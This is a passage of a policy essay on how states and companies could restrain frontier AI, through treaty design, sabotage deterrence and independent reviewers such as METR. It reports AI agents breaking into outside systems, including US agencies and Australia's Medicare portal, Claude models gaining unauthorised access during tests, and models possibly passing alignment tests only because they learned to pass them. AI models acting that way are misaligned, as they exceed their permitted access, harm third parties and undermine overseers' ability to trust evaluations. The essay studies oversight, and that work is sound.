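Suppose parties A to E agree to limit dangerous training runs. Each party that complies gives up 10 and makes all five safer, which is worth 4 to each. If everyone complies, each party gives up 10 and gets 20 in safety, a net gain of 10. If A leaves and the others still comply, A gets 16 from their restraint and gives up nothing. A is then 6 better off than if it had stayed, while the net gain for each of the others falls from 10 to 6. Every party has the same incentive to leave, but if all five do, none of them gains anything.

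Payments can change A's choice. If the other four pay A a total of 7 to stay, A gets 17, and each of the four gets 8.25 instead of the 6 it would get without A. But the money has to come from members that would stay without being paid. If all five demand payment, no one is left to fund the payments.

The members could also reserve some benefits for themselves. If they trade chips and models only with one another, and each partner is worth 2.25 to a member, a party gets 19 if it stays with the other four and 16 if it leaves. The agreement can survive one departure, because each remaining member gets 6.75 from its three partners, more than the 6 it would gain by leaving. After a second departure, the benefit from partners falls to 4.5, which is too little to keep the remaining members in. Partners are also unlikely to be equally valuable. If A makes most of the chips, the others have little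 to withhold from it and lose a great deal when it leaves.

A country can usually withdraw from a treaty by giving notice, so a penalty for breaking the rules is useless if leaving has no consequences. Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty strong enough to deter countries from staying out can deter lesser violations with milder penalties, which members are more willing to impose.

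*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) adds that a treaty must require a real change in behaviour. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had trouble with each of these requirements. Its limits were modest, and the United States refused to ratify it. Canada ratified it, but its emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target, and its government gave up on meeting the target. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty.

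### The EU votes to move refugees

On 22 September 2015, EU interior ministers voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Greece and Italy to other member states over two years, on top of 40,000 covered by an earlier, voluntary decision. Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against and Finland abstained, according to *EU states agree migrant quotas by 'large majority'*. Poland was torn but voted in favour, Agence Europe reported. The Irish Times' *EU backs plan to disperse 120,000 refugees* called it "highly unusual" to put such a matter to a vote without consensus, and predicted resentment in central Europe. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, vowed not to apply the quotas while he remained in power.

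Slovakia and Hungary challenged the decision at the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost. In September 2017, *Slovakia and Hungary v Council* held that the scheme was proportionate and helped Greece and Italy. The court also held that the governments did not have to act unanimously, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Slovakia said it would comply, while Hungary said it did not accept the judgment. By then Slovakia had taken 16 of the 902 people in its quota and Hungary none of its 1,294, according to MaltaToday's *Top EU court throws out Slovakia and Hungary's action against migrant relocation*.

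Poland offered 100 places but took nobody, and Czechia took 12 people and then stopped. The European Commission began proceedings against these two countries and Hungary in June 2017, three months before the scheme expired. In April 2020 the court ruled in *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* that all three had broken EU law. A government could turn away a particular person on specific evidence of danger, but it could not ignore the whole scheme by citing public order in general or by deciding for itself that the scheme wasn't working. The judgment imposed no fine, which would have required another case, and the scheme had already been over for two and a half years.

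The European Court of Auditors (2019), which checks EU spending, counted 34,705 people moved, about a third of the 98,256 that governments had legally committed to take and far below the first target of 160,000. Open refusal explains only a small part of the shortfall of more than 63,000, since Hungary's and Slovakia's quotas totalled 2,196. The auditors mainly blamed low registration. Greece and Italy registered fewer than 42,000 of the roughly 480,000 people who might have qualified, though five out of six of those registered were moved.

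The refusals had a larger effect on the next set of rules. According to the EU's asylum agency, EU governments agreed on a pool of 21,000 relocations or €420 million for 2026, and each contributing country can take people, pay or offer other help. This in effect charges a country €20,000 for each person it declines to take, whereas the old scheme paid countries €6,000 for each person they took in.

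Even with this choice, Hungary and Slovakia voted against the 2026 pool and four other countries abstained, according to Agence Europe's *Written procedure adopting solidarity pool for 2026 closed despite Spain's concerns* (2026). In June Euronews (2026) found that neither Hungary nor Slovakia was contributing and that only seven of the 19 countries required to contribute had chosen to take people. The pool can function without the two countries, but their refusal might encourage others to refuse.

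Relocation was unusually easy to resist because the governments that lost the vote had to offer places, check people and house them, and the majority in Brussels could not do this for them. An order to halt a training run has the same weakness, since the government that hosts the developer would have to enforce it. A decision to stop selling chips to that developer is easier to carry out than a halt, provided the countries that make the chips voted for it.

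### The whaling ban

The International Whaling Commission needed three quarters of the votes cast to ban a hunt. In 1980 a proposal to protect the sperm whale failed with 14 votes for and six against, and it would have passed if Canada had switched sides, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*. On 23 July 1982 the Commission voted by 25 to seven, with five abstentions, to reduce all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 seasons. The measure would still have passed with one more country against it. All seven opponents were whaling countries: Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil (EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*).

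A member that lost a vote could legally exempt itself from the new rule by filing an objection, as Today in Conservation's *Commercial Whaling Banned (1982)* (2020) explains. Iceland, Japan and Norway used this right in 1981 against a ban on killing minke whales with "cold" harpoons (Hansard (1981)). Norway and the Soviet Union then objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Hours after that year's meeting upheld the ban, Norway's foreign minister said the country would announce its own quota the following week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, Norway Fret as Whaling Ban Holds*.

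Japan and Iceland at first hunted whales under an exception for scientific research. Japan ran large hunts under this exception in the North Pacific and around Antarctica. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. In 2018 the Commission voted down Japan's proposal to resume commercial whaling, and Japan left the following year. It now hunts commercially in its own coastal waters. Norway kills more than 500 minke whales a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

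The moratorium still achieved a good deal. Of the eight countries with whaling industries in 1982, only these three went back to commercial hunting. According to Humane Society International, whalers killed about 70,000 whales a year at the industry's peak and a little over 1,000 a year in the two decades after 1985. The ban doesn't account for the whole fall, because whales had become scarce and catches had dropped well before 1982. But the ban has been hard to undo. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 that it was no longer necessary, far short of the three quarters needed to lift it.

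The right to object to the whaling ban kept Norway in the International Whaling Commission, where other members could keep pressing it. The ban was still useful with Norway exempt because it protected whales that other countries would otherwise have killed. A limit on dangerous AI might be less effective with even one exemption, because a single project that went badly wrong could harm the countries that had kept to the limit.

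### Paying members and shutting out outsiders

The Montreal Protocol combined payments to poorer members with a ban on trade with non-members. According to Barrett, rich countries had put $2.27 billion into its Multilateral Fund for poorer members by July 2007. The trade ban covered both ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them.

Barrett reports that members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. Threats to cut off trade often aren't believable, since carrying them out also hurts the countries that make them. But these members had a selfish reason to follow through, because if they reduced production and kept buying from outsiders, the business would move abroad. When Russia threatened to break the rules, the others hinted that they would restrict its trade, and this worked too.

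The payments also made the threat fairer. Barrett thinks it is acceptable to punish a country that benefits from others' efforts without contributing, but not one that has little interest in the problem and can't afford to help. The fund removed that objection by covering poorer countries' costs. But rich countries now needed reasons to keep paying as well as to cut their own production.

The ozone treaty benefited from conditions its negotiators could not have created. The damage was severe, the substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2011) explains American support for Montreal and rejection of Kyoto by what the United States expected to gain and lose from each. On this account, the fund and the trade ban did little to win over the most powerful member, which wanted the treaty anyway.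 In a reply, Daniel Magraw objects that Sunstein underrates the differences between the two problems and that governments act on more than costs and benefits. American interests and the treaty's incentives can both be part of the explanation, because the country that most wanted the treaty could help pay for the incentives that brought in the rest.

A trade dispute gives better evidence that outsiders can change US policy. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against it twice. WTO rules then allowed the EU to retaliate with its own tariffs, and the EU chose politically sensitive products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state closely contested in the 2000 presidential election. The EU tariffs were due to start in December 2003, less than a year before the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs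 shortly before the EU tariffs were due.

The EU's threat was believable because one large economy could carry it out alone and aim it at one target. Even so, the illegal tariffs lasted well over a year. The United States later countered unwelcome rulings more effectively by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body.

### What could hold the United States or China?

Whether a government that loses the vote leaves the agreement depends largely on what it thinks it could gain by leaving. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the gain from racing is smaller than many suppose. A lead of a few months may not be enough to dominate a rival, and the rival can steal the leader's model. The paper illustrates this with rough payoffs. Two states that both hold back get 3 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 3, the same as if both had held back, and the other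 gets 0.

On these numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, although the paper concludes that it is no longer the dominant choice. Racing gives the same result if the rival holds back and a better one if the rival races. A small penalty for racing would make restraint the better choice, but only for a state that trusted its rival to hold back too. With the paper's earlier figure of 4 for racing alone, the penalty would have to be greater than 1. The other members might be unable to deter leaders who expected permanent supremacy. Barrett reaches a similar conclusion about treaties in general, that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good, because nobody believes the harsh penalties it needs would be imposed.

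An opt-out would probably keep both countries in a treaty. That may be a good compromise for rules on reporting accidents, since the reports that do arrive are still useful. For a halt, an opt-out would be nearly useless, because either country could continue the work that everyone else feared. Karp and Zhao (2008), in *A Proposal for the Design of the Successor to the Kyoto Protocol*, suggest an escape clause as a middle course for climate policy, letting a member relax its obligation without leaving. An AI treaty could let a country exceed an agreed training limit if it gave notice and admitted inspectors first. The others would then learn about the training run before it started, though they could not stop it.

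Compensation is unlikely to persuade either country to hold back. The sums in the Multilateral Fund would hardly matter to the two governments or their largest AI companies, and neither government would accept money for what it saw as its security. Money could do more to keep countries without frontier developers from leaving. A fund might pay their hospitals to repair old software before a powerful model came out, which would give their governments a reason to stay even if they lost a vote on the release.

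Benefits reserved for members would also attract these countries most. Access to the best models and to other members' safety tests would be very valuable to Kenya but much less so to the United States, whose companies build many of those models. Better access to advanced chips would be a real incentive for China, but export controls already restrict what it can buy, so a threat to withhold chips is now somewhat less effective. The United States would also have to agree to the offer, which gives it strong influence over what any treaty could promise China.

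Narrow trade limits might work against both. Members could refuse to buy AI services from developers in countries that had left the treaty. As with the ozone chemicals, members would have some reason to carry out the threat, because otherwise customers would move to developers that ignored the treaty's limits. But members would be giving up some of the best tools available, and their own companies would complain. A wider ban on goods made with AI's help would be unworkable. The ozone treaty's members dropped a similar plan for goods made with the banned chemicals because experts found it was not feasible, and far more products would involve AI.

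Members could raise penalties in steps, from a public finding to the loss of shared test results and then to trade limits. Small penalties suit small violations, such as a late report, and members are more likely to impose them. The EU's relocation scheme had no intermediate penalty between a complaint and a court case that took years. The steps should be in the treaty from the start. Members of the ozone regime agreed on most of the limits before they settled the procedure for non-compliance, and countries that feared strong enforcement then accepted only a weak procedure. Yet even well-designed penalties would mostly hold the United States or China to rules they could accept. Neither is likely to give up a project it considers essential to its survival to avoid losing some export sales.

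### If no joint decision binds

If rules can't restrain either country, each may try to stop the other by sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the great powers are already in this position. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. The threatened state would therefore disable the project, and a rival that expected this would not try to build superintelligence.

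Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe measures, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a training run. States could then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the site, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. They consider bombing probably unnecessary, because the milder measures are effective and hard to prevent. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

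*Superintelligence Strategy* expresses little faith in a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper also argues that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that states make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. Inspections would help to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections.

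MAIM resembles a unanimity rule without a vote. Hendrycks and colleagues say a project can expect an attack if any rival considers its risk unacceptable, so every state capable of sabotage has a veto, and the most alarmed of them decides whether the project continues. In the earlier five-party calculation, giving everyone a veto blocked more than half of the good projects. A state without skilled hackers or missiles has no veto. An attacker doesn't have to hear the project's defence first or pay for the damage if its fear was mistaken.

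*Against racing to AGI* considers the idea worth studying but doubts that it would stay peaceful. Well-funded projects may become very hard to hack, especially if they use AI to find and repair their own flaws. GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unknown flaws makes this more plausible than it was in 2025, though attackers could use the same ability. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a secret model there, and the victim might have nuclear weapons.

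The threat also has to be widely understood. Each side must believe that the other would attack, and must see why. Covert sabotage doesn't help much with this, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. That gives saboteurs good cover, but a developer that blames a software bug has no new reason to expect an attack from its rival.

Even if the standoff is stable, *Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence will slow AI down only temporarily. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so a dangerous project may eventually not need a large data centre that a rival can find and hit. The paper argues that the delay would still be valuable if people use the time to make AI safer, especially if a catastrophe seems close.

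Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades either. They expect states that want more capable AI to accept inspections, since rivals are less likely to attack a project they can inspect. That would lead back to negotiation, but the states able to threaten sabotage would have most of the bargaining power.

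## What can independent review of a developer achieve?

Independent review needs much less agreement than a treaty, because a single company or government can set it up. The weakest review bodies can only give advice, which the developer may ignore. Others can require the developer to answer in public, or can delay or overturn its decisions, and a few can replace the people who made them.

Even one reviewer can help a lot. In the earlier five-party example, if A decides alone, 15.9% of harmful projects and 84.1% of good ones go ahead. Suppose a reviewer judges as well as A does and makes independent errors. If A acts on the average of its own and the reviewer's estimates, 7.9% of harmful projects and 92.1% of good ones go ahead. If the reviewer can block a project, these figures fall to 2.5% and 70.8%. When a wrong launch is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the average loss per project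 is 0.87 if A decides alone, 0.43 if it averages the estimates and 0.27 if the reviewer can block.

But a reviewer that sees only the tests A picked tends to repeat A's errors, so its review adds little. A company can also choose a friendly reviewer, stop paying an unfriendly one or close the review body. The body's influence therefore depends on who appoints, pays and informs its members, and who can abolish it.

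The table compares five bodies, in rough order of formal power. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. The entries for Meta's board and Anthropic's trust are based on the rules each company published when it set up its body, and the entry for OpenAI's committee reflects the company's 2025 restructuring.

| Body | Strongest formal power | Who chooses the members | Financial tie to the company | Who can end it |
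|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI ethics council (2019) | Giving advice | Google | Google ran it | Google, at any time |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Publishing its findings | METR, at Anthropic's invitation | Donors fund METR; Anthropic supplies laptops and office space | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halting a release | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI in 2025 | The foundation, but it would have to answer to two state attorneys general |
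| Meta's Oversight Board | Overturning decisions about particular posts | The Board and its trustees; Meta chose the first co-chairs | Meta funds it through a trust | Meta, by letting the money run out |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing most of Anthropic's directors | The trustees; Anthropic chose the first ones | Trustees own no Anthropic shares | A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders |

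All five depend on the company for most of their information, although Meta's board also hears from users.

### Advice and public answers

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was to meet four times that year and had no power over any product. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her statements about transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

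Google had created the council with a blog post and could end it just as easily. The council had not yet advised anybody, so the dispute was about who sat on it. Google had wanted a range of political opinion but had picked the members itself, so no outside group had much reason to defend the council when Google gave it up.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Before the Board heard its first cases in 2020, Meta made it harder to abolish by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund it. Meta promised another $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct but not for a vote on a case. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. It can reject the Board's advice about general policy but must reply publicly within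 60 days.

A 2023 case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Oversight Board's binding decisions and its recommendations. Hun Sen, then the prime minister, had threatened political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, and Meta left it up as newsworthy. The Board overturned that decision and also urged Meta to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta took the video down, as it had to, but refused to suspend the accounts.

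The Board reported in 2025 that Meta had carried out or made progress on about three quarters of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. That figure relies partly on Meta's own reports, and a company will more readily accept small changes than expensive ones. Still, it is a good record for advice that nobody can enforce. The duty to reply probably helped, because Meta had to give a reason each time it refused.

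The Board had no say in Meta's biggest recent policy change. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and for not showing that it had checked their effects on human rights. The Board could rule on individual posts under the new rules but could not restore the old rules.

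An AI developer could copy parts of this design. In 2022 the Board received about 1.3 million appeals and published about a dozen full decisions, so it had to rely on Meta to apply each ruling to similar posts. A frontier developer makes only a few major releases a year, so a review board could examine all of them. But it would have to rule on a downloadable model before release, because the developer couldn't recall copies the way Meta can take down a post that is already public.

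### The power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can intervene before a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped lead the committee when the company created it in May 2024. He left the committee that September, when it became an independent committee of the board, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed the change, and OpenAI made commitments to them. Under these commitments, the committee belongs to the foundation and can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the release meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI would have trouble quietly abolishing the committee, because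 the two attorneys general could object.

The committee is less independent of the company than this suggests. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, though Kolter did not. The foundation's wealth was mostly in OpenAI shares, so halting an important model could cost it a lot of money.

The committee also needs to hear about problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says employees had warned that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests, and managers had replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. A committee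 that relies on those managers for information may never receive such a warning. OpenAI did pause its own training that autumn, so managers can respond to danger, but a reviewer should not have to depend on them to pass on bad news. Letting safety staff report directly to the committee would help more than expanding the committee's formal powers.

### The power to replace the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, but it doesn't rule on models. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, the number of directors it elects was to rise in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The first two directors they elected were Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

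A director chosen by the Trust can question a release long before anybody considers dismissing the chief executive. The Trust can also replace directors who ignore the company's mission, whereas a board committee may have to persuade them. But under the 2023 rules, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how little control this kind of power can give. A nonprofit board governed the company, and no investor had a seat on it, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal authority to do this and gave almost no further explanation.

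By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had money at stake, because a planned sale would have let them sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. The employees' threat, which in Hirschman's terms was a threat of exit, overturned the board's decision. Altman was back within five days, and three of those four directors left the board.

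The board did win some concessions, as Altman agreed to an investigation and did not immediately regain a seat on the board. The law firm WilmerHale later found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous project. If the directors had shown the staff evidence of danger, some might have supported them. In 2026, after all, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for ways to slow down.

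The directors had also lacked information. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board with so little information about its company's most important product is poorly placed to judge the next one.

Directors elected by Anthropic's Trust could face similar pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Basu cites a leaked prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a delay that reduced the company's value by 5% would cost its owners about $100 billion. Those owners would include many employees, whose cooperation the directors would need. The Trust would be most likely to prevail if it acted early, on evidence that employees could see for themselves.

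### Reviewers inside the company

In September, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started. The team has six members, according to the EconoTimes article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

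METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

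In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. Under its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published after a release cannot prevent it.

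METR had already reviewed several developers on weaker terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR could disclose only the non-public facts that the companies approved. An outside reviewer can compare rivals that would not show one another such material.

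### What access reveals

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, before METR had employee-like access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

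The reason the risk was low affects what the public should expect from the next model. If safeguards had kept the risk low, the same safeguards might keep a more capable model safe, but if it was low because the model's abilities were limited, it will grow as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

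In November METR published two assessments, based on much deeper access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because AI that improves AI could shorten the time available for safety work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

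In August Anthropic's public report said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement may well have been true, but it would have left readers more certain than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

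Review can also uncover problems while the developer is still preparing material for the reviewer. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

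Reviewers sometimes change the developer's reasoning too. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and the second version anticipated those revisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review gave METR no power to stop a model, but Anthropic had to defend its argument to people who could check it.

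Outside reviewers can also find problems without being embedded at the company. OpenAI admitted in September that some of its agents had entered websites run by the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company had not noticed the intrusions. Görgen reports that researchers at Transluce had found them two months before OpenAI announced Transluce as one of its embedded assessors.

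### Can the reviewer stay independent?

Anthropic could veto publication of the October review and redact anything in it, but it redacted nothing. In November it had apparently given up the veto, yet it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the information could speed up other AI developers. Deeper access gives reviewers better evidence, but more of that evidence is likely to be too sensitive to publish.

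METR was free to state its main conclusions and published a table describing important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than a silent redaction. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Another qualified group could examine the same material in confidence. If it agreed with METR, outsiders would have a much better reason to believe the conclusion, and Anthropic would not have to publish anything useful to a rival.

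*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

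The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they work for an authority that can punish it. If METR published something damaging, Anthropic could decline to renew METR's access. Doing so would hurt the company's reputation, which gives METR some protection, but that protection would be weakest when the most was at stake.

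On the evidence so far, the social ties matter less than Gyges suggests. METR said publicly that Anthropic's report was inadequate and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which a captured reviewer would have avoided saying. Few people understand frontier models well enough to review them, and many of those have worked with or lived near people at the big companies. A rule as strict as the accountants' might leave only reviewers who could not follow the evidence. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, argues in the EconoTimes article that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

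In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is much to audit yet. An accountant can check whether a company followed accepted rules for recording income, but AI companies seldom make claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because it learned in training to pass such tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that many researchers can argue about it and work out a sound standard.

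Cotra wrote this before the November redactions, which show how hard it will be to get. Some evidence, such as how often monitoring misses a planted violation, would probably help rivals very little, and a company could publish it while keeping its training methods secret. Asking companies to redact by topic, rather than by how much the evidence would interest a competitor, would also make it easier to see when they were hiding something embarrassing.

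### A promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would then assess the monitoring too. Finally, an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. Under the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outside auditor judges whether the controls "are operating as intended", which is a narrower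 question than whether the company should train the model at all.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new legal requirements but left open the possibility of turning its measures into law. According to Basu, David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

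Görgen objects that the audits go to each company's own board and that no public authority receives them or can impose a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they were. The accord therefore gives auditors little formal power beyond advising, and it does not require them to advise in public. METR's right to publish goes well beyond this.

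The accord still made outside review a shared expectation among rivals, so a careful company no longer looks odd for allowing it. The government has also begun to press for it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose and pay these auditors, however, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Most of that incentive would disappear if all developers paid into a common pool and a public body assigned the auditors.

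Since July, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have met to plan their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how developers report incidents. Görgen thinks the companies are poorly placed to write that rule. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

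### Three bills with a power to block

The three proposals before Congress would give review a legal force that neither the accord nor the embedded assessors have. Each would let the government block dangerous models, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and set up evaluations of advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the two newest proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, to be the strongest and most comprehensive yet.

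Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This would reverse the present default and, in effect, write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards, although it too includes the power to block releases.

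The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with three backers, one of them a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would come closest to the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison, because the company could not ask them to leave. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so voluntary review will have to fill the gap even if Congress acts soon. Such review can be quick. METR published an assessment about three weeks after it first received employee-like access.

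A regulator with these powers could also abuse them. The Commerce Department answers to the president, and Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. An official could hold up a disliked company's model for political reasons and call the delay a safety measure. This danger already exists under an informal arrangement with no published rules. A law that required the regulator to give its reasons and let the developer challenge them in court would make a politically motivated block easier to expose.

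Developers have tried to influence how much power their reviewer will have. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Mowshowitz finds it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would override so much state law. So Anthropic, the company that has opened itself furthest to outside reviewers, seems warier of a reviewer it could not dismiss.

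### Does a reviewer represent anyone outside?

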